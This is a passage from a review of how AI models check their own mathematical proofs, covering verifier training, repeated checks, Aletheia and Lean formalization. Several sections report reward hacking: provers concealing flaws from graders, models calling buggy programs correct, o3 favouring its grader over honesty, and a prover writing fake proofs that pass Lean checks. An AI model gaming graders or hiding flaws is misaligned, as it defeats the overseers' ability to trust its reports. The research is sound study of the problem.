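|---|---|---|
| 0 (fatal flaw) | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 (minor flaw) | 0.50 at most | 0.62 |
| 1 (no flaw) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A prover always earns less reward for admitting that its proof is bad than for writing a good one. A perfect proof earns 0.76 even if the prover wrongly judges it to be bad.

As the prover improves, its remaining errors become harder to find, so the verifier needs new examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier analyzes each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier examines every analysis that raises an objection. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses with the lowest score, that score becomes the label. If it confirms none of the objections, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

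In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The paper reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgement but gives no figures. The procedure's weakness is that if every analysis misses a flaw, the proof is labelled 1 and the next verifier is trained to accept the same flaw.

### Better checking or more computation?

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts graded the proofs, so these results don't depend on the verifier's assessment.

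The scores depend on a lot of computation. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Shao and colleagues didn't run the same search with a prover trained without the self-assessment reward, so we can't tell from the scores how much that reward contributed.

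Another experiment comes closer to isolating the model's judgement. For each of 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, the prover made 32 separate attempts and revised each one up to seven times. The proofs it scored highest were much better than the average of the 32. Picking at random would only have matched the average, so the prover's scores did help identify better proofs. However, the verifier also judged the outcome, and training had rewarded the prover for predicting the verifier's scores. If both models overlooked the same flaw, the experiment would count their agreement as good judgement by the prover.

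A model's grades can differ a lot from human grades. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports an automatic regrading of DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs for the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style problems. The automatic grades averaged 73.8%, compared with a human rating of 61.9%. A different scoring rule lowered the automatic result to 57.7%.

Shao and colleagues also report that on competition problems the model didn't fully solve, it typically identified the real faults in its own proofs. This is direct evidence of self-verification, but it comes from only a few problems, and the paper gives no true positive or true negative rate measured against experts.

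### Training on verdicts alone

In *Learning to Self-Verify*, Chen and colleagues trained one copy of a model only to solve problems and another only to judge its own answers, for 1,000 steps each. They did this with three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models without reasoning training.

A second copy of the model wrote solutions, and a program compared their final answers with stored ones. The model being trained earned a reward for correctly judging whether each answer was right, but not for solving the problem. Half of the answers were wrong, so accepting all of them would have earned the reward only half the time.

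The solving scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, including MATH-500 and two years of the AIME. The checking scores are for judging solutions written by a distilled DeepSeek model.

| Model size | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to check | Checking, untrained | Checking, after training to solve | Checking, after training to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
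| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

On average, training a model to check solutions made it about as good at solving problems as training it to solve them did, and its solutions were much shorter. The 7B model used an average of 1,152 tokens after training to check and 4,458 after training to solve. Accuracy differed widely on some tests, though. On the 2025 AIME, the 7B model scored 18.1% after training to solve and 11.7% after training to check.

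Training to solve problems had no effect on the 1.5B model's checking and made the 3B model's worse. It helped the 7B model, which scored within a point of the copy trained to check. The evidence that training to solve doesn't improve checking is therefore much stronger for the two smaller models, at least when they judge another model's work. Chen and colleagues also plot the 1.5B model's progress at judging its own work and find the same gap.

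Training a model to check may teach it to notice its own mistakes while solving. In a test of this idea, GPT-4.1 planted errors in partial solutions to 1,545 problems, and the model trained to check recovered from them more often. There may also be a simpler explanation. A model can judge a final answer by solving the problem again, so practice at judging answers may also be practice at solving. In that case, the benefit might not carry over to proofs.

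Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, trained a model to solve problems and check its own answers at the same time. If C of the model's G attempts at a problem are right and W are wrong, it earns a reward of 2W/G for accepting a right answer and 2C/G for rejecting a wrong one. With six right answers and two wrong ones, each correct acceptance earns 0.5 points and each correct rejection earns 1.5. Accepting all eight would earn 3 of a possible 6 points, the same as rejecting all eight.

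After this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly judged 87.2% of its own MATH-500 solutions, compared with 73.2% for the untrained model on the same solutions. But the trained model solves 83.6% of these problems, so it would have been almost as accurate if it had accepted every solution. Its accuracy and F1 score together imply that it accepted about 99% of its correct solutions and rejected only about 27% of its wrong ones, even though the reward was designed to prevent over-acceptance.

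In choosing among 16 attempts, giving more weight to the answers that the model approved did better than a plain majority vote on four of five benchmarks, by 0.6 to 3 points, and worse on the fifth. In *SVR*, a related method from 2026, the model learns to attach a verdict and a confidence level to each draft. The verdict and confidence level then determine whether it keeps revising.

### A gold medal without the self-assessment reward

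*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia system that builds on DeepSeekMath-V2. The system officially took part in the 2026 IMO and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. It uses DeepSeekMath-V2's cycle of writing, checking and revising proofs, and largely the same reward. The main change is that the weights on the proof and the self-assessment are 1 and 0 instead of 0.76 and 0.24, so the reinforcement learning did not reward the prover for judging its own work accurately.

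The paper doesn't explain this choice or compare the two versions, so it isn't evidence that the self-assessment reward fails, but it does show that a system can reach this level without one. Part of the system, a second copy of the model, still learned to check proofs. It trained on 414,890 worked examples, 57% of which were judgements of proofs.

Moshkov and colleagues tested how well each copy judged 300 difficult proofs. Each copy judged every proof eight times, and a proof passed only if all eight judgements accepted it. Three models from other companies supplied the reference verdicts.

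| Version of Nemotron 3 Ultra | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 77.2% | 68.4% |
| After reinforcement learning on proofs | 35.8% | 87.6% |
| After training on worked examples | 30.9% | 95.5% |

Both kinds of training made the model much stricter, but there is little sign that it got better at telling valid proofs from flawed ones. When the researchers pooled 16 judgements from the two trained copies and required only 12 to be favorable, the copies together accepted 69.1% of valid proofs (the TPR) and rejected 74.6% of flawed ones (the TNR). Their balanced accuracy was therefore about 72%, compared with 73% for the original model. The test may be unfair to the trained copies, because the researchers used those copies' own scores to select the proofs.

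A strict checker suited this system because accepting a flawed proof ends the search. A valid proof that is rejected stays available for revision and can still be submitted, so rejecting it only delays the search.

### Learning to satisfy the judge

In DeepSeekMath-V2's reward, s is the verifier's opinion of the proof and may be wrong. Suppose the prover knows that its proof has a fatal flaw, and the verifier has a probability d of catching it. If the verifier misses the flaw, it gives the proof a 1. The prover's choice affects only the self-assessment part of its reward:

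- Admitting the flaw earns an average of 0.24 × d.
- Claiming a perfect proof earns an average of 0.24 × (1 − d).

The prover gets a higher average reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it only if the verifier catches it more than half the time. On VerifierBench, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 37.9% of flawed proofs. If a verifier caught a kind of flaw at that rate, the average reward would be about 0.09 for admitting it and 0.15 for hiding it. The meta-verifier wouldn't change this, because the reward multiplies its grade by an agreement score, which is zero when the prover admits a fatal flaw that the verifier missed.

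Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a similar threshold in experiments with small models. In one task, the model had to say whether a computer program was correct. It received a reward of b whenever it said "correct", with no check on whether that was true. It received r for saying "buggy" if it also gave an input on which the program failed. If the model can find such an input with probability p, honesty about a buggy program has the higher expected reward when p × r is greater than b. Honesty did not collapse in any run that started above this threshold, but in most runs well below it, the model learned to call buggy programs correct. In one of the logic tasks, a linear probe could still read the truth from the model's activations after its honesty had collapsed, so the model had not lost the information.

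Increasing the reward for admissions does not fully solve the problem. When p × r was three times b, both code models that Bottman and Oblomkov tested called about half of the correct programs buggy. A prover might likewise report flaws that aren't there if it is rewarded too much for admitting errors.

A model can also learn to produce work that a verifier scores more highly than it deserves. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues studied this outside mathematics in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), using a task where a program can compute the true quality of every response. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. One flawed verifier checked whether the model's cited reasons were sufficient but did not penalize irrelevant ones, so the model learned to cite nearly everything. Its score from the verifier reached 0.94, while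 the true quality of its explanations fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

Training against an imperfect language-model judge caused no such harm, because the judge's errors seldom changed which of two explanations scored higher. Training is risky when the judge consistently gives higher scores to a kind of worse work that the model can learn to produce. In mathematics, for example, a model might learn to call the hardest step of a proof "standard" if the verifier tends to accept such steps.

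### Evidence from OpenAI's o3

A model that has learned to write good proofs and a model that has learned to produce whatever its grader rewards behave alike as long as the grader is right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos.

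One copy of the model read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other read that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. Both were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. If a model's behavior depends on what it believes about the grader, the two copies should act differently.

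| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Later versions also sided more with the grader across 14 other coding evaluations, where the beliefs concerned harmless matters such as the style of quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little during training. This suggests the model was not just becoming more responsive to any instruction it had read about.

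The strength of the trend varied between tasks, none of which involved mathematical proof. The run also differed from DeepSeekMath-V2's training, in which a model judge scored proofs and rewarded admissions of error. The study therefore shows that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, but not that this happened to DeepSeekMath-V2. The expert grades on DeepSeekMath-V2's competition proofs are evidence that much of what it learned was real mathematics. They are weaker evidence about its self-assessments, since a prover can write many good proofs and still hide the flaws in the rest.

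### Second checks, experts and Lean

DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier is one defense against invented objections, because it removes the reward for making them. Its task is easier than the verifier's because it can focus on a specific objection. But it examines objections that the verifier has already raised, so it offers little protection against flaws that the verifier doesn't report.

New labels from experts can expose such flaws. At the 2026 IMO, the Nvidia system's own verifier gave it a total of roughly 32 points. A separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which had played no part in the competition run, gave about the same total. The official graders gave 30. The difference came entirely from two problems on which both the verifier and the jury had given too much credit. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the models share, which more model judges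 would probably not have revealed. Kong and colleagues trained their verifier on expert labels for a similar reason, but experts are slow and expensive, and DeepSeek had stopped using them for new labels by the end of its training.

Formal checking could supply labels without relying on experts or a model's opinion. In Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' method, a Claude model writes a proof in which each sentence is paired with a step in Lean. The model gets no feedback from Lean, so its mistakes stay in the proof. Lean finds the first step that fails, and another model discards the proof if the error is only in the formal code. This method produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps. The verifier trains on the prose alone. On a flawed proof, the main part of its reward is the share of correct steps it accepts times the share of incorrect steps it rejects, so it can't earn an easy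 reward by accepting every step.

With this training, Qwen3-4B labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of a held-out set of proofs, up from 48.2%. The same amount of training on PRM800K, an older set of human labels for short solutions, brought it to 60.3%. The new verifier also did better on most tests from other sources. On human-graded olympiad proofs, its balanced accuracy rose from 53.8% to 66.4%, though Claude Fable 5.1 reached 85.4% without special training. All these tests involved judging other models' proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues didn't try labelling the same proofs with a model instead of Lean, so some of the gain may come from practising on proofs.

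The labels still depend partly on models. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed 60 steps that the method had marked as mathematical errors, drawn from the two most common types, it classified 26 as sound. In most of those 26 cases, the Lean code had probably failed for a technical reason, which the second model misclassified as a mathematical error. A verifier trained on such labels may reject valid steps.

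A reward based on Lean can have loopholes too. During the training of *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a model that writes formal proofs, the pass rate rose sharply around the 80th step because the model had learned to write fake proofs that passed the checks. The developers added a program that inspects the structure of each proof for signs of cheating and restarted training from the 80th step, which largely suppressed the fakes.

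## Do repeated or separate checks catch what one self-check misses?

Without training a model further, developers can also run the same check on a proof several times, make the checker write out every step in detail, or use a checker that hasn't seen how the prover reached its proof. Each method can catch flaws that a single self-check misses, but the model overlooks some flaws every time.

### Rejecting a proof if any check finds a flaw

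In pessimistic verification, a model checks a proof several times, and the proof passes only if every check accepts it. Huang, Tang and colleagues argue in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (2026) that models often overlook errors but usually give sound reasons when they report one, so a single rejection is stronger evidence than several acceptances.

Suppose one check catches a flaw 40% of the time. Eight independent checks would all miss it with probability 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%, so at least one would catch it about 98% of the time. But rejecting a proof whenever any check reports a flaw also means rejecting more valid proofs. If each check independently rejects a valid proof 5% of the time, only 0.95⁸, or about 66%, of valid proofs pass all eight.

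Rejecting some valid proofs in order to catch more flawed ones can be worthwhile when most proofs are flawed. If 20 of 100 proofs are valid, a single check accepts 19 valid proofs and 48 flawed ones, a precision of 28%. Eight checks accept about 13 valid proofs and one flawed one, a precision of 91%.

In this example, a majority vote would catch fewer flawed proofs than a single check. If at least five of the eight checks had to reject a proof, they would catch only 17% of flawed proofs, compared with 40% for one check. Each check misses a flaw 60% of the time, so the majority will usually call a flawed proof valid.

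The 98% figure assumes that each check has a new 40% chance of catching any flaw. In practice the same model makes all eight checks and may overlook the same flaw each time. A single check catches 40% of flaws in each of these cases, but eight checks give very different results:

| How the model misses flaws | One check | Eight checks |
|---|---|---|
| Every check has a 40% chance of catching any flaw | 40% | 98% |
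| The model never sees half of the flaws, and each check catches the others 80% of the time | 40% | 50% |
| The model always catches 40% of the flaws and never sees the rest | 40% | 40% |

In the second case, more checks would never raise the catch rate above 50%. But consistent errors do less harm to valid proofs. If the model always rejects the same 5% of them, the other 95% pass any number of checks.

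### How much repeated checks help

Huang and colleagues tested three versions of the method. The simple version checks the whole proof repeatedly. The vertical version splits the proof into short chunks and checks each one with the full proof as context. The progressive version checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With three rounds, it needs at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks.

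On 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, the progressive version raised GPT-5 mini's true negative rate (TNR) to 81.6%, from about 66% with a single check. (The 66% follows from the reported balanced F1.) Its true positive rate (TPR) fell from 91.7% to 85.0%. The researchers compared costs on 300 of the solutions:

| GPT-5 mini | Balanced F1 | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 78% | $0.006 |
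| Twelve checks of the whole proof | 87% | $0.071 |
| Progressive, up to seven checks | 85% | $0.014 |

The progressive version achieved almost the same score as twelve full checks at a fifth of the cost. Majority voting made almost no difference.

These figures also show that the checks were far from independent. On the 300 solutions, a single check accepted 92.3% of the valid proofs. If the checks had been independent, only 38% of the valid proofs would have passed all twelve, limiting balanced F1 to 55%. Because balanced F1 was actually 87%, at least 77% of the valid proofs must have passed all twelve, so the checks mostly rejected the same ones.

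Kong and colleagues' trained verifier shows the same pattern. When all eight of its checks had to accept a proof, the share of flawed proofs it rejected rose by only eight percentage points, although eight independent checks would have caught nearly all of them. The share of correct proofs it accepted fell by only two points, whereas independent checks would have lowered it to 19%.

The rejections were consistent partly because some of the "valid" proofs were flawed. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5 mini had rejected although the dataset labelled them correct. They judged that it had found a critical error in 10 and a minor one in six, and that its objections to the other four were nonsense. Gemini 3 Pro had found a critical error in eight of 10 such proofs, but 18 of 20 objections from the much smaller Qwen3-30B were nonsense. Pessimistic verification may therefore lose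 fewer valid proofs with strong models than the scores suggest, though the researchers were judging their own method.

The researchers also used the method to help Gemini 3 Pro revise its solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They graded the final solutions by hand, out of 42 points. Gemini scored 13 without checking, 17 with twelve full checks per proof, and 22 with the progressive version. Each score comes from a single run, and one problem accounts for four of the five points of difference between the two kinds of checking. On another problem, both kinds lowered the score from 6 to 4. The runs with checking also used at least seven times as many tokens, so some of the gain may come from the extra work on each proof.

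### Writing out every omitted detail

A repeated check may be no more thorough than the one before. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, a paper by Yifeng Sun, describes a procedure that makes the checker expand the proof. The checker splits the proof into its smallest deductions. For each one, it writes a detailed derivation that reaches the same conclusion by the same route, and lists what the derivation uses:

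- Local context: statements from the proof that still apply at that point. An assumption made for one case, for example, no longer applies in the next.
- Outside knowledge: results from the literature, each with an exact statement, a proof or precise source, and a reason why it applies.
- Background: routine algebra and logic.

The standard proof that √2 is irrational includes the step "a² is even, so a is even." The local context for this step is that a is an integer and a² is even, and the outside knowledge it needs is that any integer with an even square is even.

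Every step starts as "open". It becomes "verified" only when the derivation is complete and every outside result has support. To mark a step "flawed", the checker must name a specific false statement or invalid inference and then confirm it on a second look. A proof passes only if every step is verified, and it fails if the checker confirms a flaw or if five rounds in a row bring no progress. The instructions forbid replacing the original argument with a different one, which should prevent the silent repairs that Naik and colleagues observed.

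In the test on 21 First Proof solutions, a method got credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if it also correctly identified a faulty step. The table gives averages over three trials.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Flawed proofs rejected, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
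| Codex 5.4, strict step-level procedure | 8 | 10 |

The strict procedure judged 18 proofs correctly, the same number as checking one sentence at a time. It caught one more flawed proof but wrongly rejected one more valid one. Most of the improvement over checking the whole proof at once could therefore come from working through the text in small pieces.

The additional flawed proof that it caught, written by Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia, had passed all three other methods in every trial. The proof involves a space X that is a double cover of a space Y, meaning two points of X lie over each point of Y. It includes the claim that the Euler characteristic of X, written χ(X), must be twice that of Y.

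For a solid's surface, the Euler characteristic is the number of corners minus edges plus faces. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Joining each point to the opposite one halves the number of each part, so the resulting surface has 4 − 6 + 3 = 1. This counting argument works for finite shapes, but the X in the proof is infinite, so the rule needs further conditions.

The proof had correctly shown that a quantity L is either 1 or −1, and that χ(Y) = ½ × (χ(X) + L). It then needed the doubling rule, χ(X) = 2χ(Y), to reach a contradiction, because substituting the rule gives L = 0. The strict procedure lists the rule as outside knowledge, so the checker has to find a proof or source that covers infinite spaces.

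Requiring explicit support also led the procedure to reject valid proofs. It rejected one for treating a group as linear, which specialists in the area assume but the general definition doesn't guarantee.

A much simpler method, prompting Gemini 3.1 Pro to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps", classified all 21 proofs correctly. Yifeng Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from online discussions of the First Proof solutions. He discarded runs of his own system whose logs mentioned this material, but its underlying model could also have seen some of it in training. The test therefore doesn't show that the detailed procedure is better than a well-worded prompt.

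### Keeping the checker away from the prover's reasoning

An, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *QED* that a model tends to accept its own arguments, errors included, when it checks a proof in the same session in which it wrote it, with all its earlier reasoning still in view. They list this among the failures that shaped the design of their open-source system for proving research results. Their earliest attempts already ran the check in a separate session, without the earlier reasoning, but the same model did both jobs and still often missed subtle flaws. They attribute this to the prover and verifier having the same reasoning tendencies. They give no error rates for either arrangement, so these are only observations from development.

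Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report a similar experience with Aletheia in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. Separating the finished solution from the chain of thought, along with better prompts, helped the model recognize flaws it had overlooked while writing. They suggest that training may encourage a model to bluff when solving a problem, or that a long chain of thought may lend misleading support to a wrong solution.

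In QED, the verifier receives only the problem and the finished proof, and it checks for different faults in different stages. A structural check compares the claim proved with the original problem, word by word. It looks up each citation to confirm that the source contains the theorem and that the theorem's conditions hold. It also checks that the proof completes every part of its plan. If the proof passes, another check goes through it step by step. The prover must mark its key original steps and write them out in full, without words such as "clearly". These rules address several faults that referees found in First Proof, including invented theorems, altered problems and hard steps without a proof.

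An and colleagues tested QED on 18 research projects that experts had proposed. With GPT-5.5 as the verifier, QED examined 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17. The experts agreed that all 17 were correct, a precision of 100%. The sample is small, so even a verifier whose acceptances were wrong 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting all 17 right. QED also solved only five of the projects, so some of the 17 proofs probably concern the same or related problems. The paper doesn't report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were valid, so the TPR is unknown.

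GPT-5.5 was also the prover in this test, so the perfect record didn't depend on using a different model as the checker, even though An and colleagues blame a shared model for some of their earlier failures. They didn't test the final system with a shared context, so it isn't clear how much separating the contexts contributed. When they removed the citation check on two problems, a key step in one attempt relied on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished research notes.

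A different model may catch errors that the one that wrote the proof would miss. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers helped most when they judged solutions from another model family. But models from different companies can miss the same error. Liu describes a flawed draft that passed 12 checks by Claude and GPT models.

### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Aletheia has three parts, all of which use Google's Gemini. A generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws, and a reviser tries to fix them. The cycle repeats until the verifier accepts a solution or the system reaches a limit on attempts. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Mathematicians then graded every solution the verifier had passed.

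| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that Aletheia's verifier passed | 212 |
| Solutions that experts could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |

The verifier's precision was therefore 31.5%, or 6.5% if only answers to the intended question count. The team lowered its count of new solutions among the 13 to five and then to four, as it found earlier solutions to other problems in the literature.

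Nobody graded Aletheia's attempts at the other 488 problems. If all of them were wrong, only about 9% of its final attempts were technically correct, and the verifier stopped 488 of the 625 flawed ones, a TNR of 78%. That would be a good score on many benchmarks, but most of the attempts that passed were still wrong because so few were correct to begin with.

Trying again after each rejection also gives flawed proofs more chances to pass, so a system that makes more attempts needs a stricter verifier. Suppose a verifier catches 90% of flawed proofs and the model makes ten independent attempts at a problem it can't solve. The chance that at least one flawed proof passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A verifier that caught 98.3%, like the eight independent checks in the earlier example, would lower this to 16%.

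All four of the new solutions contained errors that the verifier had passed:

- Problem 652: the argument was sound but relied on a theorem with the wrong exponents, from a source that experts couldn't find.
- Problem 654: one answer was right, but Aletheia's answer to a variant of the question was wrong.
- Problem 1040: the first part was right, and the second misapplied a published result.
- Problem 1051: a lemma used a strict inequality where it wasn't justified, a minor slip.

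Problem 654 asks whether, among n points in the plane with no four on a circle, one point must have almost n different distances to the others. Aletheia showed that the answer is no by putting half of the points on a vertical line and half on a horizontal one, in mirror-image pairs. Any point on the vertical line is equally far from both members of a horizontal pair, so the n/2 points on the horizontal line give it only n/4 different distances. Even if its distances to the other points on its own line are all different, it has fewer than 3n/4 different distances in total.

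Even QED's word-by-word comparison with the original problem might not have caught the 50 solutions that answered the wrong question, because some of the problems were loosely worded and the checker had to know what Erdős meant. Feng and colleagues note that when a question is ambiguous, Aletheia tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer. *Bolzano* (2026), which describes a similar, later system, states that the system's results still need human assessment.

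### What declining to answer is worth

Aletheia gave no answer to 488 of the 700 Erdős problems, or 70%. Google DeepMind (2026) calls this ability to admit failure a key feature that made its researchers' work more efficient. Aletheia's other tests show how often it declined and how accurate its answers were when it didn't:

| Test | Share answered | Accuracy of its answers |
|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench, advanced (olympiad problems) | 29 of 30 | 96% |
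| FutureMath Basic (doctoral-level exercises) | Under 60% | Over 82% |
| First Proof, first round, run A | 6 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
| First Proof, first round, run B | 6 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
| Erdős problems | 212 of 700 | 63 of 200 |

The FutureMath results show that declining to answer can reduce the number of wrong solutions a mathematician has to read. Suppose Aletheia answers 60 of 100 problems and gets 49 right. A mathematician checking its work would read 60 solutions, 11 of them wrong. If Aletheia also submitted its attempts at the other 40, and all of them were wrong, the mathematician would have to read 100 solutions, 51 of them wrong, to find the same 49 correct ones.

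However, declining to answer didn't keep Aletheia's accuracy constant. It declined most often on the Erdős problems, and its answers were also least accurate there. Part of the difference is due to the model, because the Erdős run used an older version of Gemini that Feng and colleagues describe as substantially weaker.

In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) added another check, in which Gemini 3 Deep Think reviewed each First Proof solution and could accept, reject or repair it. It rejected one solution, which left run B with no answer to that problem. It classified run A's proof with the doubling rule as fixable and revised it, but experts still found the revised proof critically flawed. Run A used the same underlying model as the reviewer, so the model may have missed the same error twice.

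A missing answer doesn't always mean that the model detected its failure. In First Proof, Aletheia sometimes reported that it had found no solution, but it could also run out of time without returning anything. Feng and colleagues don't say whether any of the attempts it withheld were correct. They suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions if those solutions were more reliable, because experts have little time to check solutions.

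## Does computer-checked proof remove the need to trust the model?

A proof assistant such as Lean can do most of the proof checking that experts have little time for. If Lean accepts a complete proof, nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement being proved means what the mathematicians intended. If a model wrote the statement too, its ability to check its own work still matters.

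### How a proof assistant checks a proof

*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) works through the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 in Lean, for non-negative real numbers a and b. On paper, the proof expands (√a − √b)² ≥ 0 to a − 2√(ab) + b ≥ 0 and rearranges.

In Lean, the author first writes the statement, with its variables, assumptions and conclusion. The word "sorry" can stand in for a missing proof, and Lean flags it. To replace it, the author writes commands that cite known theorems, mostly from a community library called Mathlib, or that have Lean do routine algebra. Lean turns these commands into a full formal proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks each step against fixed logical rules.

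One step in this proof replaces √(ab) with √a × √b. The library theorem for this requires that a is not negative, so Lean rejects the step unless the proof supplies that assumption. Lean would also have rejected ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof about the heat equation, because it needed a result for every starting point but cited one that holds only for almost every starting point.

The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. A model can make thousands of mistakes along the way, but a proof that the kernel accepts will still be a correct proof of the formal statement.

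This guarantee depends on the kernel and on the axioms, which are the assumptions a proof makes. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, and a command lists the ones any theorem depends on. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why the list matters. The security company found that Lean had two ways of extracting a piece of text, and when the requested position was enormous, one returned nothing and the other returned the entire text. This mismatch made it possible to derive that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

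Lean displayed the bogus proof as checked. The proof used an option that relies on Lean's compiled code, which the axiom list showed as a fourth axiom, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Trail of Bits also recommends developing alternative kernels so that a proof doesn't depend on a single program.

### Two very large proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. After Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a critical gap, and Wiles needed about a year to repair it. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from a researcher, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026). The proof contains 13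 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Some early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state, and about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof come from those attempts. Those lines may make the code untidy, but they can't make the theorem false, because the kernel has checked everything the theorem depends on.

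A reader has very little left to check. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A program also confirmed that the proof's conclusion matches Mathlib's statement of the theorem, so Claude could not have proved an easier theorem instead.

The second project also exposed errors in human work. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof of their classification fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to translate the proof into Lean, which took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines.

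Most of the problems they found were minor, such as typos, wrong table entries and missing assumptions. Another 34 were more serious departures from the published record. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show no group is missing from the list. Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that the theorem is true but its 1986 proof relied on a false assertion. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) identifies the counterexample as the group PSL₂(49) and reports that Axiom worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon on a new result that fills the gap.

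The false assertion had been in print for 40 years. It is better evidence of human error than most of the flags in Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, because specialists helped repair the argument and the kernel checked the repair.

The statement of the classification of finite simple groups takes more checking than that of Fermat's Last Theorem because it has to define every group on the list, including 16 infinite families of groups of Lie type and 26 sporadic groups. If one of those definitions accidentally admitted extra groups, the theorem would be easier to prove and would establish less.

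### How a wrong definition makes a claim provable

A perfect number equals the sum of its divisors other than itself. For example, 6 is perfect because 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Mathematicians have long asked whether any perfect number is odd.

Suppose a model writes the definition for positive whole numbers but forgets "other than itself". The only divisor of 1 is 1, so 1 now counts as perfect. Any larger number n has at least the divisors 1 and n, which already add up to more than n, so no other number counts. Two claims then become easy to prove:

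- "An odd perfect number exists." The proof is to take the number 1.
- "Every perfect number is odd." This is false for real perfect numbers, since 6 is even.

The kernel would accept both proofs, because both claims are true under the definition it received. The theorems contain no suspicious wording, but a reader could find the mistake by testing the definition on 6, whose divisors add up to 12.

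Such a simple test misses other mismatches. Mickus and Petkevičius describe a version of the inequality that assumes a and b are at least 1. It looks similar and has a valid proof, but it leaves out pairs such as a = b = ½. Lean also defines the square root of a negative real number as 0. If the assumptions allow a = 10 and b = −1, the theorem includes the claim that √(−10) is at most 4.5. Lean accepts this because it treats √(−10) as 0, although −10 has no real square root.

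The order of words such as "every" and "some" can also change a statement's meaning. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) gives an example from Flyspeck, the project that formally proved how densely equal spheres can be packed. The project aimed to show that within a ball of radius r, the density is at most π/√18 + c/r, with the same constant c for every packing. But one reader found that a version in the project's groundwork allowed a different c for each packing. No single radius would then guarantee that every packing's density is at most slightly above π/√18.

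### Ten OpenAI results and 218 definitions

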